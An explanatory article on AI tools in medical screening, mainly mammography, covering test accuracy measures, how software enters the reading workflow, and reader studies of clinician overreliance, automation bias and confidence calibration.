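# Overreliance, overconfidence and the displacement of clinicians in AI-assisted medical screening

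## Medical screening and where AI tools enter it

Medical screening tests people who have no symptoms of a disease, to find the few who may have it while treatment can still do more for them. *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide from the World Health Organization's European office, describes the people tested as "an apparently healthy population". Most results are therefore normal, and much of the work is looking at images with nothing to find. Developers have trained artificial intelligence (AI) programs on past images and health records to do part of that work. These programs return a score, a mark on an image, or a yes or no. Usually a clinician decides what to do with the result, but in some places no clinician sees the case.

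Screening differs from diagnosing a patient who comes with a complaint. A doctor who examines someone with a breast lump has a reason to suspect disease and a history to weigh. A screening programme starts with neither when it invites, for example, everyone in an age group. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) estimates that screening tests thousands of people for each one whom doctors would examine because of symptoms. The test separates a small group who need further tests from a large group who go home until the next round, but it does not establish who is ill.

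Most people who are screened do not have the disease, so the test can reassure or harm them but cannot lead to a cure. The harms include unnecessary investigations, which carry their own risks, and overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused the person problems. According to a leaflet for women in England, which WHO reprints, breast screening saves about 1 life for every 200 women screened, and about 3 in every 200 are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have become life-threatening.

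In pre-screening, a tool first sorts people or images before a clinician decides who needs a closer look. The word "screening" also has a looser use in medical software. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, tested a program for "screening" slides of prostate biopsy tissue from men whom doctors were already investigating. Of the 150 test slides, 109 showed cancer. Breast screening finds cancer in fewer than 1 woman in 100, so a tool's results mean something quite different there.

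The largest studies of AI in screening are of mammography, an X-ray of the breast. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the live video. Photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, show damage from diabetes. Chest X-rays can reveal lung cancer, though AI for chest X-rays is often used for diagnosis instead of screening. *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, a UK government announcement, promises such tools to every hospital trust in England's National Health Service (NHS) by 2029, but the patient in its example already had severe breathlessness and an urgent referral from his family doctor. A questionnaire or a program that runs through health records can also give each person a risk score, and staff follow up those above a cut-off.

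### Measuring a test and its misses

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A missed case is a false negative, and a flag on someone without the disease is a false positive.

Someone who has just received an abnormal result wants a different number, the chance that they really have the disease. This is the positive predictive value: the true positives divided by all positives. It depends on how common the disease is among the people tested (the prevalence) as well as on the test:

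predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The share of positive screening results that are correct depends heavily on how common the disease is. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reported that an eye-screening program had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91% in the first of three studies. Most of the paper's authors work for the program's maker. Of the people tested, 12.3% had the disease, and 60% of positive results were correct. If only 0.7% had it, about 7% of the program's positive results would be correct.

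Programmes also differ in how many people read each scan. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) contrasts the United States, where one reader usually examines a mammogram, with other countries, where two do, which is called double reading. Double-reading programmes vary in whether the second reader knows what the first decided.

The German breast programme illustrates the full sequence. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of 461,818 women at 12 sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Some of them work for Vara, the company whose software they studied. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either suspects cancer, both discuss the case with a senior colleague in a consensus conference (British programmes have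 a similar step, arbitration). If the suspicion stands, the woman receives a recall, an invitation to return for further tests. Of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their images discussed at a conference, 42 received a recall, 10 had a biopsy and 6 turned out to have breast cancer.

These checks do not catch every cancer. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, typically because the woman has noticed symptoms. Not every interval cancer was visible on the earlier images, but programmes learn of their misses mainly through these cases, and therefore late.

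A test's measured sensitivity depends on how long researchers wait before counting cases. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used the records of 45,602 women from two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. Double reading with arbitration caught 92.6% of the 352 cancers found at the original screening. It caught 48.0% once the researchers added 136 interval cancers and 235 cancers found at the next round. Both figures are correct, so anyone comparing an AI tool with human readers needs to know which kind of figure they are using.

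### Before, during, after or instead of the reading

An AI tool can sort cases before anyone reads them. In the German study, the software put a "normal" tag on the examinations it scored as least suspicious, which were 59.4% of those in the group read with AI. Radiologists saw the tag in their worklist before they opened the images. A radiologist who kept the older viewing software saw no tag, even when the colleague reading the same woman's images did. Sorting can also determine how many people read a case. In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the software's marks visible for scores of 8 and above (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*).

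A marking tool adds boxes, a heat map or a score to the image the clinician is reading, and the clinician makes the decision. In colonoscopy the marks appear while the camera is moving. A clinician who works this way may never form a view of the case without the tool, so the tool's accuracy alone is not enough to predict how well the two will do together. *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), since withdrawn, called for evidence from readers using the tool in practice, because people behave differently on a test set than in the clinic.

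An AI tool used as a check comes in after the clinician has formed a view. The German software did this with a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without marks. If the radiologist judged them unsuspicious but the software had scored them as highly suspicious, an alert outlined the suspect area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. The alert appeared 2,233 times in 260,739 examinations. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer.

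A tool can also check the first reader's work by giving its own decision as the second reader in double reading. Warren and colleagues, some of them Google researchers, tested this with a Google program. The first reader's decision was independent of the program's, and the arbitrators who settled disagreements could see the areas the program had marked. When the reader and the program both classify an examination as normal, the case usually closes after one person has looked at it instead of two.

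Finally, a tool can make the screening decision alone. In the studies by Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, operators with no experience of eye photography took one picture of each eye. The program returned "detected" or "not detected" with a short report, or a request for a better picture. (For the research, experts then graded a separate set of images.) In routine use, the clinic sees the result without an eye specialist reviewing the photographs first. This is usually called autonomous AI, although the program only picks out people for referral and does not make the final diagnosis (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, 2026). A specialist examines the patients it flags, but nobody checks those it clears.

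A triage tool goes from sorting examinations to deciding alone as soon as radiologists stop opening the ones it tags "normal", because the tag then becomes the result. Health Education England, then the training body of the English health service, therefore classed any triage tool that leaves patients without human review as autonomous and high-risk. Sossavi and colleagues found triage designs that set aside between 20% and 70% of examinations, mostly in simulations on old images. The English trial described in NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* is more cautious, with at least one specialist reviewing every scan.

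### What daily work teaches about a tool's misses

The following example is illustrative. A tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 70 have the disease. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 98%.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 199 | 255 |
| Cleared | 14 | 9,731 | 9,745 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

The numbers are invented but plausible. In the screening studies covered by *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2024 review, cancer prevalence ranged from 0.64% to 1.22%, depending partly on whether researchers counted interval cancers. AI-supported reading in the Swedish trial had a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

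A clinician who works through the 255 flagged cases soon learns about the false alarms, since nearly four in five flags are false and further tests reveal which. But a clinician who rechecks the 9,745 cleared cases will find only one missed case in about 700, even if they catch every miss. A colleague who approves every clear result without opening the file will be right 699 times in 700, just as often as the tool. Neither of them can learn much about the tool's misses from an ordinary month, and their records of agreement with it will look almost the same.

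Radiologists in the German study saw the software miss a cancer even less often. The software tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference anyway and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is one cancer in about 7,700 tagged examinations. The rate is lower than in the example partly because the software tagged only the cases it scored as least suspicious, and partly because the count omits any cancer that the radiologists missed too. The low rate is a good sign for the software's accuracy. But if the software had wrongly tagged three times as many of these cancers as normal, radiologists would still have found only one in about 2,600 tagged examinations, and they probably wouldn't notice the difference in their daily work.

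When radiologists recalled women against the tag, about 1 in 95 recalls found a cancer, compared with 1 in 7 of all recalls in the AI group. Overruling the tag saved those 20 women a delay, but it nearly always looked like a mistake afterwards. A clinician who learns from experience will therefore learn not to overrule it.

A far worse tool can stay in use under these conditions. The Epic Sepsis Model uses hospital records to calculate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was running in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone had evaluated it independently. It monitors patients already in hospital rather than screening healthy people, but staff receive its alerts in much the same way. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, its sensitivity was 33%, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one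 patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well the scores fit a whole population.

He also recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that selected patients for extra care, using past spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the program passed over many of them. A doctor could not have detected this from any single score. The auditors found it by comparing scores with illness across 49,618 patients.

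The risks with tools like these are that clinicians trust them too much or are replaced by them. Clinicians who trust a tool too much may follow it when their own judgement, properly used, would have been right, or become surer of a result than its accuracy warrants. People interviewed by Health Education England expected this especially from junior staff and non-specialists. Replacement can happen openly, as readings, hours or posts pass to software, and the *Interim guidance* warned that the loss of staff capacity might be irrevocable. It can also happen while every post is still filled, if a clinician signs the result but the tool has in effect made the decision.

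## Overreliance, or following the tool when it is wrong

Following a screening tool is usually right, because most of its results are correct. The table lists overreliance alongside the other possible outcomes.

| | Clinician follows the tool | Clinician rejects its output |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Justified reliance | Underreliance |
| Tool is wrong | Overreliance, if the clinician's own judgement, properly used, would have been right | Justified rejection |

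A clinician who agrees with a tool when it is wrong has not necessarily relied on it too much, because some cancers leave nothing visible on the image. If software clears such an image and the radiologist agrees, the radiologist would have missed the cancer without the software too. To identify overreliance, a researcher has to know how the same clinician would have read the same image alone. Some experiments measure this by having clinicians read every image twice, once with the tool and once without. Others only compare cases where the tool was right with cases where it was wrong, which makes their results harder to interpret.

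Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, is one cause of overreliance. A clinician can also follow a wrong output out of haste or fear of a lawsuit. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for the opposite tendency, which leads to underreliance. Underreliance is one possible reason why physicians in a trial that Sánchez reviewed gained nothing from a language model that, working alone, scored far higher than they did.

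### False flags and missing flags

When a clinician acts on a false flag, which is an error of commission, further tests usually reveal the mistake within weeks. Missing a disease because the tool did not flag it is an error of omission, and it may stay hidden until an interval cancer appears or the next screening round detects the disease.

The two errors also take different amounts of work to avoid. A flag marks a place on the image, which a radiologist can examine in seconds. Without a flag, the radiologist has to search the whole image as thoroughly as if the software were off, and nearly always finds nothing.

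In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) at the University of Nottingham measured both kinds of error in the same people. They tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first examined 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later they examined the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial program that marked every region it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale of 0 to 100.

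The researchers deliberately included many of the program's mistakes in the set. The program had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something suspicious in 14 healthy women. It was right about the other 32 cases, of which 26 were cancers and 6 were normal.

On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it, which means the typical reader found 10 of the cancers alone but only 5 or 6 with the program. These misses are errors of omission, and they meet the strict definition of overreliance because the first round showed that the readers could find many of these cancers by themselves.

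The false flags had the opposite effect from the one automation bias would predict. Among the 14 healthy women with false flags, specificity rose from 21% to 39% when readers could see the program's marks, meaning that they correctly cleared more of these women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper in the journal *Radiology*, describes one of these cases. The program had marked three regions, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read alone, but only two did so with the program. Perhaps the low scores reassured readers who were already unsure about a spot.

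The order of the rounds could also explain both results, because all ten readers worked alone in the first round and with the program in the second. If they had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, whatever the program did.

Readers' gaze changed when the program was wrong. On cancers that the program had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with the program, against 0.47 without it. On its false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) found no change in gaze where the program was right. If readers had merely grown quicker or less careful by the second round, their gaze should have changed on those cases too.

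The weak point in this argument is that readers who search less when there are no marks should do so whether the tool missed a cancer or the breast is healthy, since they cannot tell which is the case. The set contained only six normal cases without a false flag, too few to check this, and the authors list the small number as a limitation.

The gaze data are also weak evidence of how the readers missed the cancers. The authors think that readers searched less when the program failed to mark the right area. But the drop of 0.03 fixations per second is only about one fixation every half minute, while the readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without the program. A rate for the whole examination cannot show whether a reader's eyes ever reached the tumour.

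*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* describes another eye-tracking experiment, in which 12 screening radiologists read mammograms with and without a different program. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that their sensitivity and reading time were similar either way and that the program may have drawn their attention to suspicious areas. This is compatible with the Nottingham result, because an average over all cases can hide a loss on the few cancers that the software misses, and directing radiologists' attention to marked areas helps only when the marks are in the right place.

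### How much experience protects

An older experiment from Cologne made automation bias in mammography widely known. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal or harmless finding to probable cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had chosen themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

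| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are larger than the one in Nottingham, but they measure something different, the gap between readings with right suggestions and readings with wrong ones. The radiologists never read without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave. They also had to choose a specific category rather than just decide whether to recall the woman, so choosing the neighbouring category counted as an error even if her care would have been the same.

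The wrong suggestions misled all three groups, but when a suggestion was too high, the inexperienced radiologists followed it further than the others did. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), a Munich study of brain scans, tested the effect of false flags from real software. The program marks aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and bleed into the brain. About 2% of people have one, so false flags easily outnumber true ones, as they do in cancer screening. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart. In each session they used the program for half of the scans and worked without it on the other half, which avoids the order problem in the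 Nottingham study.

The tool flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there on ten of the scans. Without the tool, the three least experienced radiologists rated the flagged spot "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. When they could see the flag, they did so in 7. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of the 30 readings, up from 9. The three moderately experienced radiologists gave the "certainly not" rating 18 times without the tool and 14 times with it, a change that could be due to chance. The three most experienced gave it 19 times in both cases.

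The least experienced radiologists also gained the most from the program. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the study was so small that this fall could be due to chance. If a hospital had withdrawn the program because of their errors, they would have missed the aneurysms they found only with its help.

The Munich radiologists' comments show that clinicians can follow a flag without believing it. Two said they would feel obliged to order a follow-up for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Many also assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the program to miss very little, and worried little about what it might overlook. That assumption can lead to errors of omission, but the researchers could not test this because they had selected the scans for true and false flags.

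*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Ankara that found a sharper divide between junior and senior doctors. Twenty trainee radiologists read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The estimates were deliberately wrong for about half of the trainees. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and in 45.3% when it was wrong. In cases of cancer, the figures were 92% and 48%. For trainees in their last two years, the overall figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

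These senior trainees resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in Cologne, so experience alone cannot explain the difference. The Ankara trainees had a written description of the findings and could check the estimate against it. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points. The Cologne radiologists had to judge the image itself, and a wrong category was harder to disprove.

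The Ankara results also show a kind of underreliance. Even when the AI estimate was right and came with a written interpretation, the junior trainees put only 57.3% of cases in the correct BI-RADS group. These trainees also followed the AI when it was wrong, so telling them to trust it less would probably not have helped.

These studies suggest that experience protects better against false flags than against missing flags. The senior radiologists in Munich dismissed the false flags, and the Nottingham readers cleared more of the healthy women with false flags. But the Nottingham readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, still missed cancers that they had found when reading alone. The Munich result also rests on only three senior radiologists, and the Cologne figures show that a wrong category can mislead specialists too.

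### The same wrong advice from a colleague

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether clinicians defer to machines in particular or to any advice that arrives before they have made up their own minds. They sent eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who see many chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

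Both groups did much worse when the advice was wrong, and labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as often. A hospital that asks its staff whether they trust a tool may therefore learn little about how they use it.

A later experiment with the same X-rays, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did find that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. However, its participants saw only correct advice, so it cannot show whether the label would also have made them follow wrong advice more often.

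Gaube and colleagues also concluded that some physicians are especially easy to mislead. Of the radiologists, who each received wrong advice in two cases, 27.5% misdiagnosed both and 28.3% diagnosed both correctly. But two cases are too few to sort people into types. These shares imply that wrong advice led to a wrong diagnosis about half the time. If every radiologist had that same chance of error, about a quarter would get both cases wrong and a quarter would get both right, which is close to what happened. The results for the other physicians, of whom 41.7% got both cases wrong and 17.3% got both right, are also close to what a single shared error rate would produce.

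Differences between the X-rays are better established. The gap between right and wrong advice was especially large for two X-rays, in which the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung. Radiologists know that they often miss things in these places. A program or colleague that misses the same things as the clinician gives little protection against these errors.

Gaube and colleagues point out that a human adviser differs from a program in some ways. Doctors usually look at the case themselves before asking a colleague, and they can ask how sure the colleague is. A program that marks the image from the start gives them neither opportunity. Knowing about the danger may not be enough to avoid it, since physicians in a trial that Sánchez describes still reasoned worse when given wrong suggestions, even though they had taken a course on AI.

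### When the help outweighs the harm

A tool can cause errors of omission and still help readers find more cancers overall. Suppose a program flags 90 of 100 cancers and misses 10. If the Nottingham figures held, readers working alone would find 7.1 of those 10, and readers with the program would find 3.9. Overreliance would cause readers to miss about 3 more cancers. The program would therefore have to help them find more than 3 extra cancers among the other 90 to increase the total.

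How large that gain must be depends on the program's sensitivity:

gain needed on flagged cancers = loss on missed cancers × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ sensitivity

With the Nottingham loss of 32 percentage points, the formula gives these results.

| Program's sensitivity | Cancers it misses per 100 | Of these, lost through overreliance | Gain needed on the cancers it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 1.6 | 1.7 points |
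| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 points |
| 80% | 20 | 6.4 | 8.0 points |
| 65% | 35 | 11.2 | 17.2 points |

The last row matches the program's sensitivity on the Nottingham test set, where it flagged 26 of 40 cancers. The gain is also limited by how many of the flagged cancers readers would find alone. If they would already find 97% of the 90, the program could add at most 2.7 cancers and would do more harm than good.

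Double reading does not remove the problem. Suppose two readers work independently and either can recall a woman. They would find 92% of the cancers that the program misses if they worked without it, but 63% if they used it. The loss is 29 percentage points, compared with 32 for a single reader. It could be larger in practice, because two readers who look at the same unmarked image are likely to miss the same cancer.

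*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how AI advice affected people reading X-rays. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI improves overall accuracy if it is right in more than about 26% of cases. For the students in the study, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the threshold is about 42%. Most tools on the market should easily exceed both thresholds. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and in screening a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary recall.

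The best evidence from real screening on whether AI helps radiologists find more cancers than it causes them to miss comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same specificity in both groups. AI-supported reading therefore caught nearly 7 more of every 100 cancers. Any cancers the radiologists missed because the AI had not marked them were outnumbered by the extra cancers they found, but the number missed this way cannot be calculated from these totals.

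A screening programme can benefit overall from the software and still have a problem with overreliance. The software helps some women, but radiologists miss cancers in others because it did not mark them. If radiologists could use the marks and still search the rest of the image as carefully as before, both groups would benefit.

### How far the experiments apply to a clinic

The main objection to the reader experiments comes from Sánchez, who argues that they show radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice. In Nottingham, two thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in ordinary screening, and the program was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. In Cologne, 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong. The participants knew that no patient depended on their answers. The Nottingham figures also come from only ten readers and 14 missed cancers, and from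 one company's program, which the readers had little experience using.

A set with many cancers also changes how people read. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists who read a set with many added cancers had markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the radiologists who had originally screened the women. People who expect cancer appear to look harder and recall more women. In ordinary screening, readers working alone might therefore find fewer than 71% of the cancers that the software misses, so following the software when it is wrong would lower their detection rate by less.

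Other differences could make the loss larger in a clinic. Readers have some reason to doubt a program that is wrong in nearly half of the cases. In a clinic, the software's misses are rarely discovered, so a radiologist may stop looking for them. The Nottingham experiment cannot show which of these influences is stronger, so the fall from 71% to 39% could overstate or understate what happens in practice.

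However, the *Reader bias* study provides some independent support for the direction of the effect. When its radiologists had AI support, their sensitivity fell by 7%, their specificity rose by 28% and they worked 38% faster. As in the Nottingham result, they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Both results could partly mean that software makes readers less inclined to recall anyone.

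Researchers also have a practical reason to use test sets full of errors. The German programme found one cancer per roughly 7,700 examinations tagged as normal. At that rate, researchers would need about 108,000 tagged examinations to collect 14 such cancers, the number in the Nottingham set. Even then, they would have only the cancers that radiologists caught despite the tag, and would not know what the same radiologists would have seen without it.

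Large trials have the reverse weakness. They follow real patients, but researchers usually plan them to detect a benefit, and Sánchez notes that few are large enough to detect harm. The MASAI trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading can find more cancers overall, but much weaker evidence that radiologists search an unmarked image as carefully as before.

### Deferring to a better tool

The definition of overreliance is hardest to apply when a clinician defers to a tool that is usually more accurate than she is but is wrong in this case. Suppose a radiologist is right in 90% of cases and the tool in 95%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 14 cases out of 100, and the tool will be right in 9.5 of these and the radiologist in 4.5. If she knows nothing else about the cases, her best policy is to defer every time, even though she will then be wrong in about a third of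 the disagreements.

It would be unfair to count all 4.5 of those errors as overreliance, as a strict reading of the definition would. Her first opinion was right, but she was following the best rule she had. Judgement that is "properly used" includes knowing how far to trust one's own opinion. If the image is ambiguous and the tool has the better record, deferring is good judgement, even when it leads to an error.

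Her evidence is stronger in some cases than in others, though. Suppose she can see a kind of mass that she identifies correctly 99% of the time, while the tool is still right 95% of the time. If they disagree about such a mass, she is right in about 84% of cases. Deferring because the tool is better on average would be overreliance, since she would be ignoring what she knows about this patient.

A clinician who defers rationally will stop following the tool when the contrary evidence is strong enough, while one with automation bias will tend to favour its output anyway. Nobody can tell the two apart from a single case, but a pattern over many cases is more informative. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment rated wrong advice about one point lower than right advice, so as a group they had noticed a problem with it. They still made the wrong diagnosis in about half of the cases where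 the advice was wrong, which looks more like automation bias than rational deference.

In screening, a tool's overall accuracy is also the wrong basis for deferring to it, because a program that cleared everyone would be right more than 99% of the time and find no cancer. A radiologist who sees something suspicious on an examination that the tool has cleared needs to know how often such a finding turns out to be cancer, and how much worse it would be to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman. If a miss is much worse, it can be right to recall the woman even when the tool is probably correct.

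The tool's accuracy figures must also be up to date. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, wrote in an editorial on the Nottingham study that even experienced radiologists used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. Radiologists cannot assume that the old figures still justify deferring to the tool until someone has tested the new version on local patients.

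## Overconfidence, or being surer than one's accuracy warrants

A radiologist who overestimates how likely she is to be right will overrule a tool too often, and one who underestimates this will sometimes accept the tool's answer when her own was right. A tool can also change how sure a radiologist feels without changing her decision.

Confidence is how likely a clinician thinks it is that a decision is correct. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, and calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's judgement of their own work, gives the example of a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements and is right about 70% of the time.

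Suppose a radiologist is 90% certain of each of 100 readings, and 78 of them are right.

gap = average confidence − share correct = 90% − 78% = 12 percentage points

She is overconfident by 12 points. If 95 readings had been right, she would be underconfident by 5.

Confidence can be compared directly with accuracy only if it is expressed as a probability. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the probabilities that 227 radiologists had given for findings on chest X-rays. If a radiologist put the chance of pneumonia at 20%, Martin counted this as a "no" with 80% confidence. Many other studies use ratings, such as 4 out of 5. These can show that confidence rose, but they are a poor measure of overconfidence because 4 out of 5 does not necessarily mean 80% certain.

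In screening, a clinician's confidence can be close to her accuracy on average but far above it on flagged cases. In the earlier example, 70 of 10,000 people have the disease, and 97.9% of the tool's results are correct. A clinician who is 99% sure of every result is overconfident by only about 1 percentage point overall. But only 56 of the 255 flags are correct, so she is overconfident by 77 points on flagged cases. Researchers therefore need to measure calibration separately for flagged and cleared cases.

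Good calibration also does not mean that a clinician knows which of her answers are wrong. A radiologist who is right in 78 of 100 cases and reports 78% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings cannot help her choose which cases to check again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. (It has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a test.)

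Overconfidence can fall while confidence becomes a worse guide to which diagnoses are correct, as happened in a German trial of 68 medical students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave the students three written cases. Half used ordinary resources such as web searches, and the others did the same and then tried again with ChatGPT. With confidence ratings out of 10 treated as percentages, the ChatGPT group was overconfident by 6 points before using the program and underconfident by 7 points afterwards. These students had at first been surer of their correct diagnoses than of their wrong ones, but with ChatGPT their confidence no longer predicted which diagnoses were correct.

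The students without ChatGPT were overconfident by 28 points, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT improves calibration, because the two groups already differed by 22 points when both first did the same task without it. That earlier difference must come from chance or from one group knowing it would get help later.

### Trust in the tool, in a decision and in oneself

Researchers use "confidence" to mean a clinician's trust in the tool, certainty about a single decision, or general belief in their own ability. The calibration sum above uses only certainty about decisions.

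In the Ankara experiment, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked trainee radiologists to rate their confidence in the AI's risk estimates. When the estimates were wrong, the median rating was 1 out of 5 among senior trainees and 3 among junior trainees. These ratings measure trust in the tool, whereas *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment* measured clinicians' confidence in their own general ability. In that study, 77% felt at least "confident" in identifying depression, but a clinician who feels this way can still be unsure about a particular patient.

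A clinician can also rely too much on a tool while feeling unsure. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students. The participants diagnosed each ear without help and then again with probability scores that, unknown to them, the researchers had invented. On the three images where the scores pointed to the wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, while average confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6. When the scores were right, average confidence was 4.3. Many participants had followed the wrong scores without much confidence in their diagnosis, but their calibration still got worse because they were right less often and felt just as sure.

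Clinicians can also be overconfident without relying on the tool, as when an expert is 95% sure that tissue is healthy and dismisses a correct warning. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested software for Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI output in nearly 16% of cases. Experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right, and the researchers suspect that this confidence led experts to prefer their own judgement.

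Guidance that reduces either overreliance or overconfidence may worsen the other. According to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong AI advice. But self-confidence can keep people from following good advice too. In the experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Participants working alone were right only 37% of the time, and the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would have done better to switch more often.

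### How a tool could raise confidence without raising accuracy

Clinicians may treat a tool's agreement as independent proof that they are right. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting skin cancer, many clinicians became more confident by using AI as a "validator" for decisions they had already made. Agreement justifies less confidence when the clinician and the tool tend to make the same mistakes.

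Suppose a radiologist is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a tool in 90. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 74 cases and be right in 72 of them, so agreement justifies about 97% confidence. If the tool errs only where the radiologist also errs, they will agree in 90 cases and be right in 80 of them, so agreement justifies only about 89% confidence. A radiologist who assumes the errors are unrelated would be overconfident by about 8 percentage points. If she saw the tool's answer before forming her own, agreement may justify even less confidence.

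A clear result can also reassure a clinician too much. In the example of 10,000 people, 99.3% are healthy before testing, and 99.86% of those the tool clears are healthy. A clear result should therefore make a clinician only about half a percentage point more confident that an average person is healthy. It should change her estimate more if she has already seen something suspicious. If she puts the chance of disease at 20% and her errors are unrelated to the tool's, a clear result lowers that chance to about 5%, which is still seven times the average risk.

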